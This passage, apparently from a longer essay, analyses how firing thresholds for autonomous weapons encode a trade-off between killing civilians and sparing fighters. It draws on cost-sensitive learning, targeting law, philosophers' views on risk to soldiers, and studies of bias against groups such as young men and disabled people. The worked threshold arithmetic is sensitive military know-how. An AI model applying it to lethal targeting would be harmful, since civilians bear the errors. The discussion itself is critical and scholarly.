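*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule for any choice between two classes. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling both C and M does not change the decision. Acting on the less likely possibility can also be right. In Elkan's example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraud costs it far more than annoying a customer.

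The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold of t implies a ratio of C to M of t/(1 − t). A weapon with a threshold of 0.9 behaves as if killing a civilian were 9 times as bad as sparing a fighter. At 0.99, the ratio is 99. Small changes near the top of the scale matter a great deal, since moving from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight on civilian life. At 0.5, the two mistakes count equally. Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim for the greatest accuracy and so use 0.5 implicitly. An engineer who asked only for the most accurate classifier would therefore give killing a civilian and sparing a fighter the same weight, perhaps without noticing.

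The lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) arrive at nearly the same rule in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. They multiply the value of an attack's intended effect by the probability of achieving it, and compare the result with the value of the harm to protected people multiplied by the probability of that harm. If the weapon, once fired, is as likely to kill a civilian target as a fighter, and killing a fighter always brings the full military benefit, their comparison reduces to the threshold above.

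The benefit is often smaller. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a rebel commander whom a capable deputy would soon replace. Suppose C is 9 times M, but killing the commander would bring only a third of the hoped-for benefit. The threshold then rises from 0.9 to about 0.96. A weapon that estimates only whether the man is a fighter cannot make this adjustment, so unless somebody makes it beforehand, it is left out.

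### Why an accurate system can flag mostly civilians

The probability p that a flagged person is a fighter depends on the base rate, which is the share of fighters among the people scanned, as well as on the system's accuracy. If a system catches 95% of fighters and wrongly flags only 5% of civilians, fewer than 95% of the people it flags will be fighters when the base rate is low.

Suppose the system scans 1,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters. On average it flags 47.5 of the fighters and 5% of the 950 civilians, also 47.5 people, so half of the 95 people it flags are civilians. If it gives no further information about them, each has a 0.5 probability of being a fighter, and attacking them all would make sense only to someone who thinks killing a civilian is no worse than sparing a fighter.

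If a better system cut the false-positive rate to 1% and still caught 95% of the fighters, it would flag 9.5 civilians and 47.5 fighters, so about one in six people flagged would be a civilian. That would meet a threshold of 0.8 but not 0.9. To meet 0.9, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 180, and to meet 0.99, no more than about one in 2,000.

Raising the threshold on the old system would also reduce false positives, but it would let more fighters escape. If a stricter setting flagged 1% of civilians and caught 80% of fighters, it would flag 38 fewer civilians than the original setting and miss 7.5 more fighters. An army that kept the original setting would accept about five more civilian deaths for each additional fighter it killed.

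The same system gives very different results when the share of fighters changes. If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, one in 20 of those it flagged would be a civilian. If only five were fighters, more than nine in ten of those flagged would be civilians. A manufacturer can test how often the system recognises fighters and civilians, but the commander has to estimate the share of fighters at a given place and time.

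### How much doubt the law allows

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I provides that a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". According to Lawfare, the negotiators chose "considered" over "presumed" to avoid confusion with the presumption that certain captured people are prisoners of war. They did not settle how much doubt it takes to rule out an attack. If any doubt were enough, the firing threshold would be 1, and no weapon that works with probabilities could fire at a person. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have always attacked some targets despite doubt.

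States nevertheless disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack. Haque, a legal scholar, compares their positions in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any uncertainty, and Spain is similarly strict. France and the United Kingdom protect a person only if substantial doubt remains, and add that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The ICRC thinks the threshold depends on the circumstances, including the value of the target and the harm a mistake would do. Many military lawyers instead ask whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back.

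The ICRC's reading is close to the formula, because C and M change from one attack to the next and the threshold changes with them. Schmitt and Schauss defend this kind of balancing. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects that it would permit soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians. He is right that the formula can permit this. If sparing a fighter would be ten times as bad as killing a civilian, the threshold is 1/11, so the formula permits an attack on someone with a 90% chance of being a civilian.

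Haque thinks pure balancing overlooks the moral difference between killing and letting die. He would forbid soldiers to kill anyone intentionally, however much was at stake, unless they reasonably believed the person was a combatant. Above this minimum, the certainty he requires depends on how much harm each mistake would do. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his view, a reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader, while an attack on someone who does minor office work for an armed group might require near-certainty. On this view, soldiers must accept whatever risk is necessary to become certain enough, or hold their fire.

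Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, replies that the minimum should be a preponderance of the evidence, which in a civil court usually means more likely than not. She also argues that, above that minimum, giving extra weight to the difference between killing and letting die counts that difference twice.

Ferzan's standard could be written into software as a threshold of 0.5. Haque's is harder to encode because he also requires enough evidence to justify having any belief. He discusses a 2015 coalition airstrike in Mosul that destroyed the Razzo family's homes and killed four people. Drones had filmed the homes for a total of 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening a gate for cars. The coalition took this as a sign of controlled access to an Islamic State building. Haque answers that men also open gates at ordinary homes. Evidence that is equally likely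 whether the people are civilians or fighters should not change p. Even if an analyst or a machine had put p at 0.9, no one could tell from that figure whether it was based on 95 minutes of video or three weeks.

The United States, which never joined Additional Protocol I, long rejected the presumption of civilian status, and its 2015 Law of War Manual asserted that customary law contained no such presumption. The 2023 revision requires attackers to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The Pentagon's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, wrote in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that commanders could still make timely decisions based on good-faith assessments of the available information.

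The revision gives no figure either, which some critics thought a serious fault. In Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, Brian Cox finds it unthinkable to advise a commander to presume that a target is a civilian without being able to say what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. In Articles of War's *Redefining Doubt*, by contrast, the legal scholar Arthur van Coller considers a fixed, quantifiable threshold unrealistic because information in war is so poor. He would have attackers treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian until a good-faith assessment removes or lessens the doubt.

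The manual's effect depends on people who can insist that it be followed. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses the Pentagon of deliberately weakening such safeguards, including by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

Van Coller's advice could work for an officer, who can decide that the doubt has gone without saying how small it had to become. Software that fires on a score needs a set score at which it stops treating a person as a civilian. Each time it fires, such a weapon mechanically applies the kind of formula that Schmitt and Schauss offer only as an aid to thought. They warn against applying their formulas mechanically because the value of an attack's effect cannot be expressed mathematically.

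### Why the number may not hold in the field

A threshold has its intended meaning only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the people who score 0.9 are lawful targets. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, users can set the threshold directly from how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. Armies will find both conditions hard to meet.

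Elkan describes a simple kind of classifier that tends to rank cases in the right order but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He proposes testing to find which score corresponds to the desired probability, and setting the threshold there. This takes a lot of data when the threshold is high. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the people above the threshold are civilians, testers would need to check about 300 of them without finding a civilian. The test conditions would also have to resemble those in which the army means to use the weapon. Even if the average error rate were low, the rate could be higher for some groups of civilians.

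Even a well-calibrated system's scores become inaccurate if the base rate changes. Suppose engineers trained it on pictures of equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and it gives a man a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that he is a fighter. In a valley where only 5% of people are fighters, Elkan's correction reduces those odds to 9 to 19, a probability of about 0.32. An army that left the threshold at 0.9 without correcting the scores would attack people like him, who are more likely to be civilians than fighters.

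Elkan's correction assumes that only the proportions of fighters and civilians have changed, and that each group still looks as it did in training. If fighters now wear jeans instead of uniforms, or smoke blurs the picture, knowing the new base rate won't correct the score. The system may not even give a lower score in such conditions, because a network can assign high confidence to wrong answers about pictures unlike those it was trained on.

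An enemy will also try to cause such errors. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, mentions fighters who hide their weapons or travel with a child, and an enemy who intercepts a trusted data feed and replaces what it shows. She suggests that an aircraft that normally confirms targets in several ways may have to abandon its mission if it is left with only its own camera.

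Even a modest chance of deception greatly increases the chance of error. Suppose the feed from the same valley gives a probability of 0.99 that a man is a fighter, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the feed is fake. A fake feed is no evidence about him, so in that case the probability falls back to the base rate of 5%. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05, or just under 0.9. A commander who required 0.99 would wrongly think she had reached it. Articles of War's *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot* adds that much of this information now comes from private companies, such as satellite operators, and asks whether commanders can be expected to know how to check it.

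### What machines can recognise

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) is optimistic about what machines can recognise. He notes that no civilian vessel could reasonably be mistaken for a warship. On land, an anti-tank weapon might still attack heavy construction vehicles by mistake. Wood holds that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform and reliably recognise the usual signs of surrender, such as laying down arms and raising hands, and that some existing weapons include this ability.

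Even if a machine can recognise raised hands, a commander would need to know how often her own weapon fails to do so at the distance and in the light in which she means to use it. She would also need to know what the system is estimating. A system that looks for uniforms may correctly give a score of 0.99 to a uniformed soldier lying wounded and unconscious in a trench, although the probability that he is a lawful target is zero.

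Wood accepts that recognising the wounded is difficult and that a weapon's distance and sensors limit what it can do. He argues that the law expects less of a pilot than of an infantryman standing over a trench, because the pilot can find out less. On that principle alone, an army could lower what the law expects of it by fitting poorer cameras. The argument therefore depends heavily on the limits Wood accepts on where and when an army may use a poorly equipped weapon.

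Civil wars are harder still, because fighters may wear no uniform and civilians may carry guns for protection. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, so p can be close to 1 while a man is shooting and fall sharply when he goes home. Wood proposes holding fire until a person does something violent. He thinks object recognition can establish whether someone is armed and aiming at friendly troops. He admits that it is much worse at identifying a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by telephone, and suggests that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians unless it had conclusive evidence otherwise. This would produce more false negatives in order to protect people who are only making a call.

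Wood also imagines a small armed drone that an army sends into an enemy headquarters in a city. It recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He expects it to kill three to five of the civilian staff, whereas a bomb would kill all of them. He concludes that the law would require the army to prefer the drone. He also concludes that the drone's mistakes would not breach the principle of distinction, because the army is attacking a military building and the drone is not an agent that could attack anyone.

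Wood's comparison with the bomb is persuasive, but his legal argument considers doubt about the building instead of doubt about the person. The commander is sure that the headquarters is military, but nobody asks whether the cleaner is. Haque's minimum applies to individuals, so it seems to protect her if it covers what a weapon does on a soldier's behalf. Even if Wood is right about the law, somebody still set the drone's threshold for identifying a rifle. With a stricter threshold, the drone would probably kill fewer cleaners but also fewer officers.

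### Nobody chose these weights

An engineer might object that she never judged a civilian's death to be 9 times as bad as missing a legitimate target. She may have picked 0.9 because it was a round number, or 0.99 because she distrusted the scores and would have accepted 0.9 if they had been calibrated. In either case, the implied ratio doesn't reflect what she values.

This is a fair objection to reading motives into a number, so the claim is only that the weapon behaves as if the two mistakes were weighted in that ratio. The people in front of the weapon face the same risk whatever the engineer had in mind. Once someone has shown her what the number implies, she is also making a decision if she leaves it unchanged.

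A designer could also set the threshold without weighing costs. Following Haque, she might forbid any attack below 0.95, even if a mistakenly spared fighter could kill hundreds. The formula, by contrast, would lower the threshold as M rose. Her limit doesn't imply that she set C at 19 times M, because she would keep it whatever the value of M.

But she still has to explain why she chose 0.95 and not 0.99. Any limit below 1 exposes some civilians to attack in order to stop some fighters, and with a limit of 1 the weapon would never fire. The limit also applies to one person at a time. If a weapon attacks 200 people who each have a p of exactly 0.95, it will kill ten civilians on average, even though every attack satisfied the rule. A designer who cares about that total is again weighing the harm of one mistake against the harm of the other.

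Human soldiers make the same trade when they decide whether to shoot. US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq had to have "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, and a 2013 White House policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields demanded "near certainty", but neither standard specified a number. Human performance is also too poor to serve as a safe baseline. Just Security reports that the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians. That was over 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, and flawed or outdated intelligence seemed to explain many of the deaths. A written numerical threshold at least lets outsiders test the weapon against it and argue about the figure.

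However, a soldier can change his threshold with the situation, as the ICRC's reading of the law expects. He can demand more certainty about a man walking away than about one who seems to be raising a rifle. Software could do this too. In Elkan's banking example, the cost of approving a fraud depends on the size of the payment, so the threshold differs from one payment to the next. A weapon could use different values of M for different targets, but somebody would have to draw up a table in advance of how much each kind of target was worth. An error in that table would affect every weapon that used it.

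Soldiers can also hold fire when they have no doubt. Devitt recounts a story from Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan watched a little girl herding goats circle their position and report it to the Taliban by radio. Scharre thinks the law may have allowed them to shoot her, but they did not. A firing threshold could not have protected her, because if p is 1 and sparing a lawful target carries any penalty, the formula favours an attack however large C is.

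## Whose safety the system protects

A designer setting a firing threshold weighs a civilian's life (C) against the harm a spared fighter may later do (M), often to soldiers on the weapon's own side. Philosophers and officers disagree about how much danger those soldiers should accept to spare civilians, and most of them had human soldiers in mind.

A weapon can also put some people at greater risk than others without anyone intending it. If it misidentifies shepherds as fighters more often than it misidentifies shopkeepers, shepherds are less safe.

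### How much risk soldiers must accept

In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin published guidelines for fighting terrorists who live among civilians. As Luban (2011) summarises them in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, an army should put its soldiers' safety below that of its own state's civilians and civilians under the state's effective control, but above that of all other civilians. A state has effective control of a territory if it has authority there and can exercise it.

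The case for this order rests on the idea that a soldier is a citizen in uniform. A democracy must protect its citizens' lives, so it owes a soldier a justification whenever it sends him into danger, especially if it conscripted him. Defending the country is a good justification. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, find no compelling one for putting him in more danger to spare the terrorists' neighbours in territory the state does not control. The terrorists put those neighbours at risk by fighting from among them, so the terrorists bear the main responsibility for what happens to them. The army must still keep civilian harm proportionate and try to reduce it further, for instance by warning people to leave. Israel made more than 150,000 warning phone calls during one operation in Gaza.

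Kasher and Yadlin complain that critics have reduced their position to "our soldiers before their civilians". In a 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books, they pointed out that their rule depends on who controls the territory, not on nationality. They also deny that soldiers should face no risk, which would be impossible in ground combat, and say the choice is between justified and excessive risk. These corrections are fair, but on a foreign battlefield their rule still sets the order of priorities that critics object to.

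Two other philosophers, Margalit and Walzer, reply by imagining that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seizes an Israeli kibbutz and the Israeli army has to retake it. The civilians inside might be Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against Israel, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. Margalit and Walzer think the soldiers should take the same risks for all four groups. Their guideline is to fight near the other side's noncombatants "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants". *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* quotes this guideline in order to criticise it.

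The guideline covers only dangers that the soldiers themselves create. Margalit and Walzer do not think the United States owes Afghans health care, and they accept that a state may risk soldiers to rescue its own citizens without having to do so for anyone else's. In the 2009 exchange they also argue that warnings are not enough, because some people always stay behind. They may be old or sick, afraid of looters, or have nowhere to go. To find out whether a street is empty, an army has to send somebody to look, and that person may get shot.

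Luban supplies the missing argument for treating foreign civilians like a soldier's own. A soldier has a special duty to protect his own people from the enemy, but he owes everyone the duty not to kill bystanders with his own weapons. He may still choose to be heroic for his compatriots, as long as he gives foreigners the minimum care he would owe his own civilians. That seems right, and it undermines any ranking of one group of civilians above another. The argument doesn't establish how high the minimum is, and neither does the law, which requires soldiers to do what is "feasible" to spare civilians without defining the word.

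The philosopher Thomas Hurka comes closer to a rate of exchange between soldiers' and civilians' lives in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014). In his view, soldiers' deaths count for less because they gave up their right not to be killed in war when they joined the army, but count for more to their own nation because they are its citizens. Hurka thinks these considerations may roughly cancel out, so that one soldier counts about as much as one enemy civilian. But he also holds that killing is worse than failing to save. An army that could rescue either group, but not both, might be justified in saving n + 1 of its soldiers and leaving n enemy civilians to die. To be justified in killing n civilians, it must save "rather more than n + 1" soldiers.

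Hurka does not say how many more. He also describes a view that conscripts give up less than volunteers do. If that is correct, an army of conscripts could justify giving somewhat more weight to its soldiers' safety. That would support Kasher and Yadlin's position, though probably not enough to justify putting soldiers first.

Both Hurka and McMahan, another philosopher of war, think that an army with an unjust cause cannot claim such a rate. McMahan calls the doctrine that soldiers may endanger additional civilians to protect themselves the "priority of combatants", and says it cannot possibly hold for people fighting an unjust war. A designer can do little with this condition, because she doesn't know which wars her weapon will be used in, and every government that buys it will say that its cause is just.

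### A person approaches a post

Suppose a sentry system guards soldiers in a small post on foreign territory. At night its camera picks up a person 200 metres away who is carrying something. The system can fire now, or wait until the person is 50 metres away and the camera image is much clearer. If it waits, an attacker has a one-in-five chance of killing a soldier, and the system will still shoot one civilian in 20 by mistake.

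On a road near a market, perhaps 10 of every 100 people who approach are attackers. Firing early would kill all 90 civilians, while waiting would kill four or five civilians and two soldiers. Near the front line, perhaps 80 of every 100 are attackers. Firing early there would kill 20 civilians, while waiting would kill one civilian and 16 soldiers.

Luban compares such choices by a risk transfer ratio, the extra risk to civilians divided by the risk that soldiers avoid. Firing early has a ratio of about 43 on the market road and about 1.2 near the front line.

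None of the three views would let the system fire early on the market road. Kasher and Yadlin require attacks to be proportionate, and killing about 85 additional civilians to save two soldiers can hardly be that. Near the front line, the views would lead a designer to different settings:

- Following Kasher and Yadlin, she would probably have the system fire early, since they count soldiers' safety as part of the military advantage. She would also need a second setting for territory under the state's effective control, where civilians come before soldiers, and a map to show which setting applies.
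- Following Margalit and Walzer, she would use one setting everywhere, and would choose it by imagining that the people approaching were her fellow citizens. If she also believed, as Kasher and Yadlin do, that an army should put its own civilians before its soldiers, the system would have to wait even where waiting cost more soldiers than it saved civilians.
- Following Hurka, she would have the system wait, because firing early would kill 19 more civilians to save 16 soldiers. If 90 of every 100 people were attackers, firing early would save 18 soldiers and kill nine or ten more civilians, and that might be enough.

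All three views mainly concern civilians who happen to be near a target, so they don't fit this case easily. Here the system aims at the civilian himself because it has misclassified him as an attacker. Hurka requires a much stronger justification for killing people intentionally than for killing them as a side effect, so his rate may be too lenient for a sentry. Haque requires a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, which might also rule out firing at 200 metres.

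Walzer wants soldiers to accept "some risk" to spare civilians. Kasher and Yadlin object that each commander would interpret this according to taste, an objection that applies more strongly to software than to soldiers. The designer of a sentry system has to enter a specific distance and score rather than "some risk", and two designers who both agree with Walzer could choose very different ones.

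### When only a machine is in danger

If nobody is inside the post, waiting puts no soldiers at risk and the three views no longer conflict. Kasher and Yadlin's argument depends on what a state owes its citizens in uniform, and a state owes a machine nothing. The machine can wait until the person is within ten metres, then switch on a light and call out. If the person is carrying a bomb, the army loses some equipment.

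Walzer admired a British soldier of the First World War, Frank Richards, whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars where German soldiers might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside, although Germans could then have come out shooting. Walzer thought Richards had done only what we should expect of a soldier. A robot could shout the same warning without endangering anyone on its own side.

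Luban assumed that an army must either fight at close quarters, where its soldiers run more risk, or from a distance, where it kills more civilians. He mentioned drones that could be more careful from a distance, but set them aside as science fiction. An expendable machine differs slightly from those drones because it can go in close while its users stay away. It can be safer for civilians even if it sees no better than a soldier, provided that it waits longer before shooting, which it can do because it is expendable.

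An army may still have reasons not to wait. If soldiers are asleep behind the post, losing the sentry leaves them exposed, so some of their risk belongs in M. A munition low on fuel may have to attack soon or crash. Machines also cost money and may be scarce. Luban rejects counting soldiers extra for being useful to the army as well as human, because he considers it double counting. A machine's only value is its usefulness. Its loss can count as a military loss, but an army that keeps the same threshold after removing the soldiers from the post is killing civilians to save equipment.

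### Simpson and Müller on fair shares of risk

Simpson and Müller ask whether autonomous weapons distribute risk fairly, using a model from civil engineering. A bridge must withstand loads and floods up to a certain limit. This required reliability, or tolerance level, reflects the cost of greater strength, the harm a collapse would do, and who would suffer it. Engineers must build to that level, inspectors must check that the bridge meets it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a sound bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody is to blame.

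For autonomous weapons, a public authority would decide how reliably a system must attack only fighters, then test and license each system. Commanders would have to use it within the licensed conditions. If the authority could justify an error rate of, say, one civilian attacked for every 100 fighters, and everyone complied, nobody would be to blame for the civilian's death. Simpson and Müller accept that this leaves a gap in blame, though a smaller one than the gap Sparrow describes.

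The civilians never agreed to this risk, so somebody has to show that it is fair to them. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. They compare several ways of reducing the 40 expected deaths:

| Policy | Effect on individual risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Falls to 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
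| F | Falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; rises to 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| G | Falls to zero for 10 million people and to 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | Falls to 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but a million people can object that it makes their risk five times greater to benefit others. Nobody can make that objection to G, because everyone is safer than before, although some gain more than others. H would be fairer still. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can work like G when H is unavailable. In this comparison, the soldiers who stay out of danger correspond to the group in G whose risk falls to zero, and the enemy's civilians to the group whose risk is only reduced.

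They therefore set two conditions. The weapon must put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the remaining risk must be as low as technology allows. The first condition commits them to rejecting the priority of combatants. They expected some weapons to meet both conditions, especially in the air, under water and on nearly uninhabited land. They also thought a system that attacked only armoured vehicles and artillery might meet them on the border of eastern Ukraine.

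Whether a weapon meets the first condition depends on which human army it is compared with. NATO's pilots over Kosovo stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of anti-aircraft fire, and bombed less accurately as a result. A weapon could be safer for civilians than those pilots but more dangerous than infantry going from house to house. The condition is therefore easiest to meet for the armies that have been most careless, unless the comparison is with an army that takes proper care.

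In the second condition, "as low as technology allows" must mean as low as possible for a weapon that does a given job, because a weapon that never fires is feasible and kills no civilians. Somebody then has to decide how well the weapon must do that job, which brings back the choice between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians.

Another difficulty is whom the authority that sets the tolerance level answers to. A bridge inspector answers to a public that includes the people who use the bridge, but the civilians endangered by an exported or deployed weapon usually live under a different government and cannot vote out the officials who license it. Simpson and Müller recognise that these civilians have not consented, and they want international organisations to hold states to account. A tolerance level is also hard to check. As with a drug's side effects, a single death does not show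 whether the level has been exceeded. The authority needs reliable totals of the fighters and civilians attacked, but the army that holds the best records has an interest in how they look.

Simpson and Müller also concede that their conditions may not be sufficient. If an army that risks no soldiers goes to war more readily, civilians may be safer in each battle but less safe overall.

They spend longer on the objection that being killed by a robot is especially horrifying or disrespectful. They compare it to people's early reluctance to use self-checkout machines, and expect it to fade as robots become familiar, as objections to artillery did. This may be a good prediction, but people can stop objecting to something because it has become familiar, whether or not their objection was justified.

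### How one threshold can treat two groups differently

Suppose a new weapon halves the number of civilians killed in a district but doubles the risk to its shepherds, because it mistakes their crooks for rifles. On average it meets Simpson and Müller's first condition, but for the shepherds, using it amounts to policy F. If the reason for accepting G is that everyone becomes safer, the condition has to hold for each group separately, and testers have to know how often the weapon makes mistakes about each group.

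Such differences can come from the training data, the sensor or the features in the profile. If the training pictures contain many rifles and few crutches, the system may mistake a crutch for a rifle. A thermal camera may show a man's outline but not the colour of his clothes or his insignia. A profile that treats running towards a post as threatening will endanger people running towards it to escape something else.

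Disabled people may be at particular risk because many profiles are based on ordinary bodies and ordinary responses. A deaf man wouldn't hear the South Korean sentry gun's request for an access code, and its speech recognition might fail for someone with a speech impairment. A system that identifies surrender by raised hands would miss the surrender of someone who cannot lift their arms.

Civilian software can have very different error rates for different groups. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified people in photographs by sex. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These figures don't transfer to weapons, because misclassifying someone's sex is a different error from wrongly identifying them as a target, but they do show that a single accuracy figure can hide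 a large difference between groups.

In war, the group at issue is often men of "military age". In a 2019 policy note on targeting people, the British organisation Article 36 gives the example of signature strikes, which are drone attacks on men whose identities are unknown but whose behaviour or other characteristics seem to mark them as terrorists. It reports the criticism that the categories behind these strikes depend on sex and race, and so weaken the protection of civilian men. The note gives no error rates, so it explains how the bias could arise but not how large it is.

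Better data would not necessarily remove this bias. Suppose a valley contains 1,000 young men, 200 of them fighters, and 1,000 other people, 10 of them fighters. The system applies the same threshold to everyone. In each group, it catches 90% of the fighters, and 90% of the people it flags are fighters.

| | Young men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 |
| Civilians flagged | 20 of 800 | 1 of 990 |
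| Risk to a civilian | 1 in 40 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A civilian young man is about 25 times as likely to be flagged as any other civilian, even though one in ten people flagged in each group is a civilian. This is because fighters are more common among young men, so the system flags more young men, including more civilians.

An officer could reasonably say that the young men are more likely to be fighters. That explains the system's behaviour, but a farmer of 25 can still ask why he should run this risk because of what other men of his age do. The system could lower his risk to that of his neighbours only if it flagged no more than one of the 800 civilian young men, and it would then probably miss many more fighters, some of whom would kill soldiers. Making the risk equal among civilians therefore raises the earlier question of how many soldiers' deaths are acceptable.

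A separate, stricter threshold for young men would have the same drawback. An army might also make the bias worse without noticing. If it records every young man it kills as a fighter unless somebody proves otherwise, and later trains a new system on those records, the system will learn that nearly all the young men were fighters.

### The objection to target profiles of people

Article 36 argues that autonomous weapons should not target people at all. Its simplest reason is that the legal categories don't match anything a sensor can detect. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on what he is doing and why, which can't be determined from a gun, a jacket that looks like a uniform and a certain way of moving, even taken together.

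An army could respond by clearing an area and using the weapon there. Article 36 warns that this would gradually reverse the burden of proof. People inside a danger zone would have to show that they are not lawful targets, and someone who stayed behind with a sick parent could not show this on a thermal camera. Margalit and Walzer made a similar point about people who remain after a warning.

Article 36 also objects to profiles that would work perfectly. It holds that a person should not be killed on the basis of a calculation somebody completed earlier, without anyone considering him as a human being or being able to explain why he in particular was attacked. Simpson and Müller would probably call this a feeling that fades as people get used to robots. But the demand for an explanation doesn't depend on horror at robots. Even relatives who were used to robots could reasonably want to know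 more about why a sentry shot him than that his score was 0.93.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a September statement, likewise asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and welcomes the UN draft's references to bias. Earlier bans, including those on blinding lasers and exploding bullets, also treat people differently from objects. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover the sentry gun but would not protect the farmer with furniture in his truck, because that munition targeted vehicles. Article 36 recognises this limit and wants further rules for weapons that target objects.

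### Why driverless cars are an imperfect comparison

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving, including rules on whose safety the software may put first. Under these rules, if a crash is unavoidable, the software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It must not offset one victim against another, although programming that reduces the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

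The last rule resembles Margalit and Walzer's position, with the car's passengers in place of the soldiers. The rule on personal features would also forbid a target profile that counted being young and male as evidence against someone.

But a car isn't supposed to hit anybody, so its designers can treat every collision as a failure and refuse to rank the people in front of it. A weapon that targets people has to sort them into those it may attack and those it may not. Some of the relevant features are personal, such as whether a soldier is unconscious.

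Road users also share the risks and benefits of traffic to some extent, since most pedestrians sometimes travel by car. Simpson and Müller consider a closer parallel from *The Wind in the Willows*, a world where only toads drive and the other animals always walk. Civilians facing another country's weapons are in the same position as the animals that walk.

The German rule is also aimed at deliberate ranking, but a detector can rank people without being instructed to. A car endangers a wheelchair user if it fails to detect her. A weapon can endanger her by failing to detect her near its target, or by misclassifying her as a fighter.

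A calibrated system cannot let personal features count only in a person's favour, so that looking like a child lowers the score but looking like a man never raises it. The average score has to match the share of fighters, so if children's scores go down, adults' scores go up. A designer could instead leave age out of the score and add a separate instruction to hold fire whenever the camera recognises a child. That would leave everyone else's score unchanged, but it would protect only the children the camera recognises.

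## Fixing acceptable civilian harm in advance

A firing threshold addresses the risk that the person targeted is a civilian. A weapon that never made that mistake could still kill civilians, because its warhead also endangers anyone near a lawful target. Proportionality limits this harm, but if no human decides at the time of engagement, someone must set the acceptable level of harm in advance. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several ways to do that. The Israeli army reportedly set numerical limits on civilian harm in Gaza in 2023, although people still approved the strikes.

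### Three parts of one judgement

Zając, following the legal scholar Amoroso, divides a proportionality judgement into an estimate of the civilian harm, an estimate of the military advantage, and a verdict on whether the harm is excessive. Different people can do the three parts, since a commander can rely on an analyst's estimate of the harm even if she could not produce it herself.

Software already helps to estimate the harm. A program can use the size of a bomb and the position of a bridge to predict whether the houses beside the bridge will collapse. Zając calls this physics rather than ethics, and notes that even sceptics about autonomous weapons accept that machines could do it. That is true of the blast, but the number of people in the houses can't be calculated from physics. If that number is wrong, the program will get the deaths wrong even if it predicts the collapse perfectly.

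Some of the harm comes later. If the bomb also damages a power station, people may die of treatable illnesses because they can't charge their phones to call an ambulance. Lawyers disagree about whether the law counts such deaths, but Zając insists that they count morally. Because power stations and waterworks are usually in fixed locations, he proposes that staff officers load those locations into the weapon and restrict attacks near them.

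Military advantage is harder to express as a number because it depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a single tank may matter little, but it matters a great deal if the tank blocks the road an army needs for its main offensive. If the commander then chooses another road, it matters little again. Commanders can seldom say how many lives an attack will save, which would be the easiest figure to compare with civilian deaths. Soldiers in the middle of a fight reason more crudely and may shoot at a tank because they fear it will kill them, or because a missile worth $80,000 is a good trade for a tank worth several million.

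Even with both estimates, a commander would have to compare unlike things. Zając discusses an American captain who, under fire with two wounded men, fired missiles at a building he knew contained a mother and her child. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, Hurka's rough parity between soldiers and enemy civilians would allow this, but not if six civilians had been inside. Few cases are so simple, because attacks also maim people and destroy homes. Zając thinks we would call someone insane for holding that saving one life justified making seven families homeless but not eight.

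The law doesn't define acceptable civilian harm that precisely, and lawyers generally accept that an attack is not a violation when its proportionality is a close call. Haque would reverse this and forbid any attack that isn't clearly proportionate. A human commander can follow either standard without a numerical limit, but a weapon that compares an estimate with a limit has to be given one.

### Arkin's ethical governor

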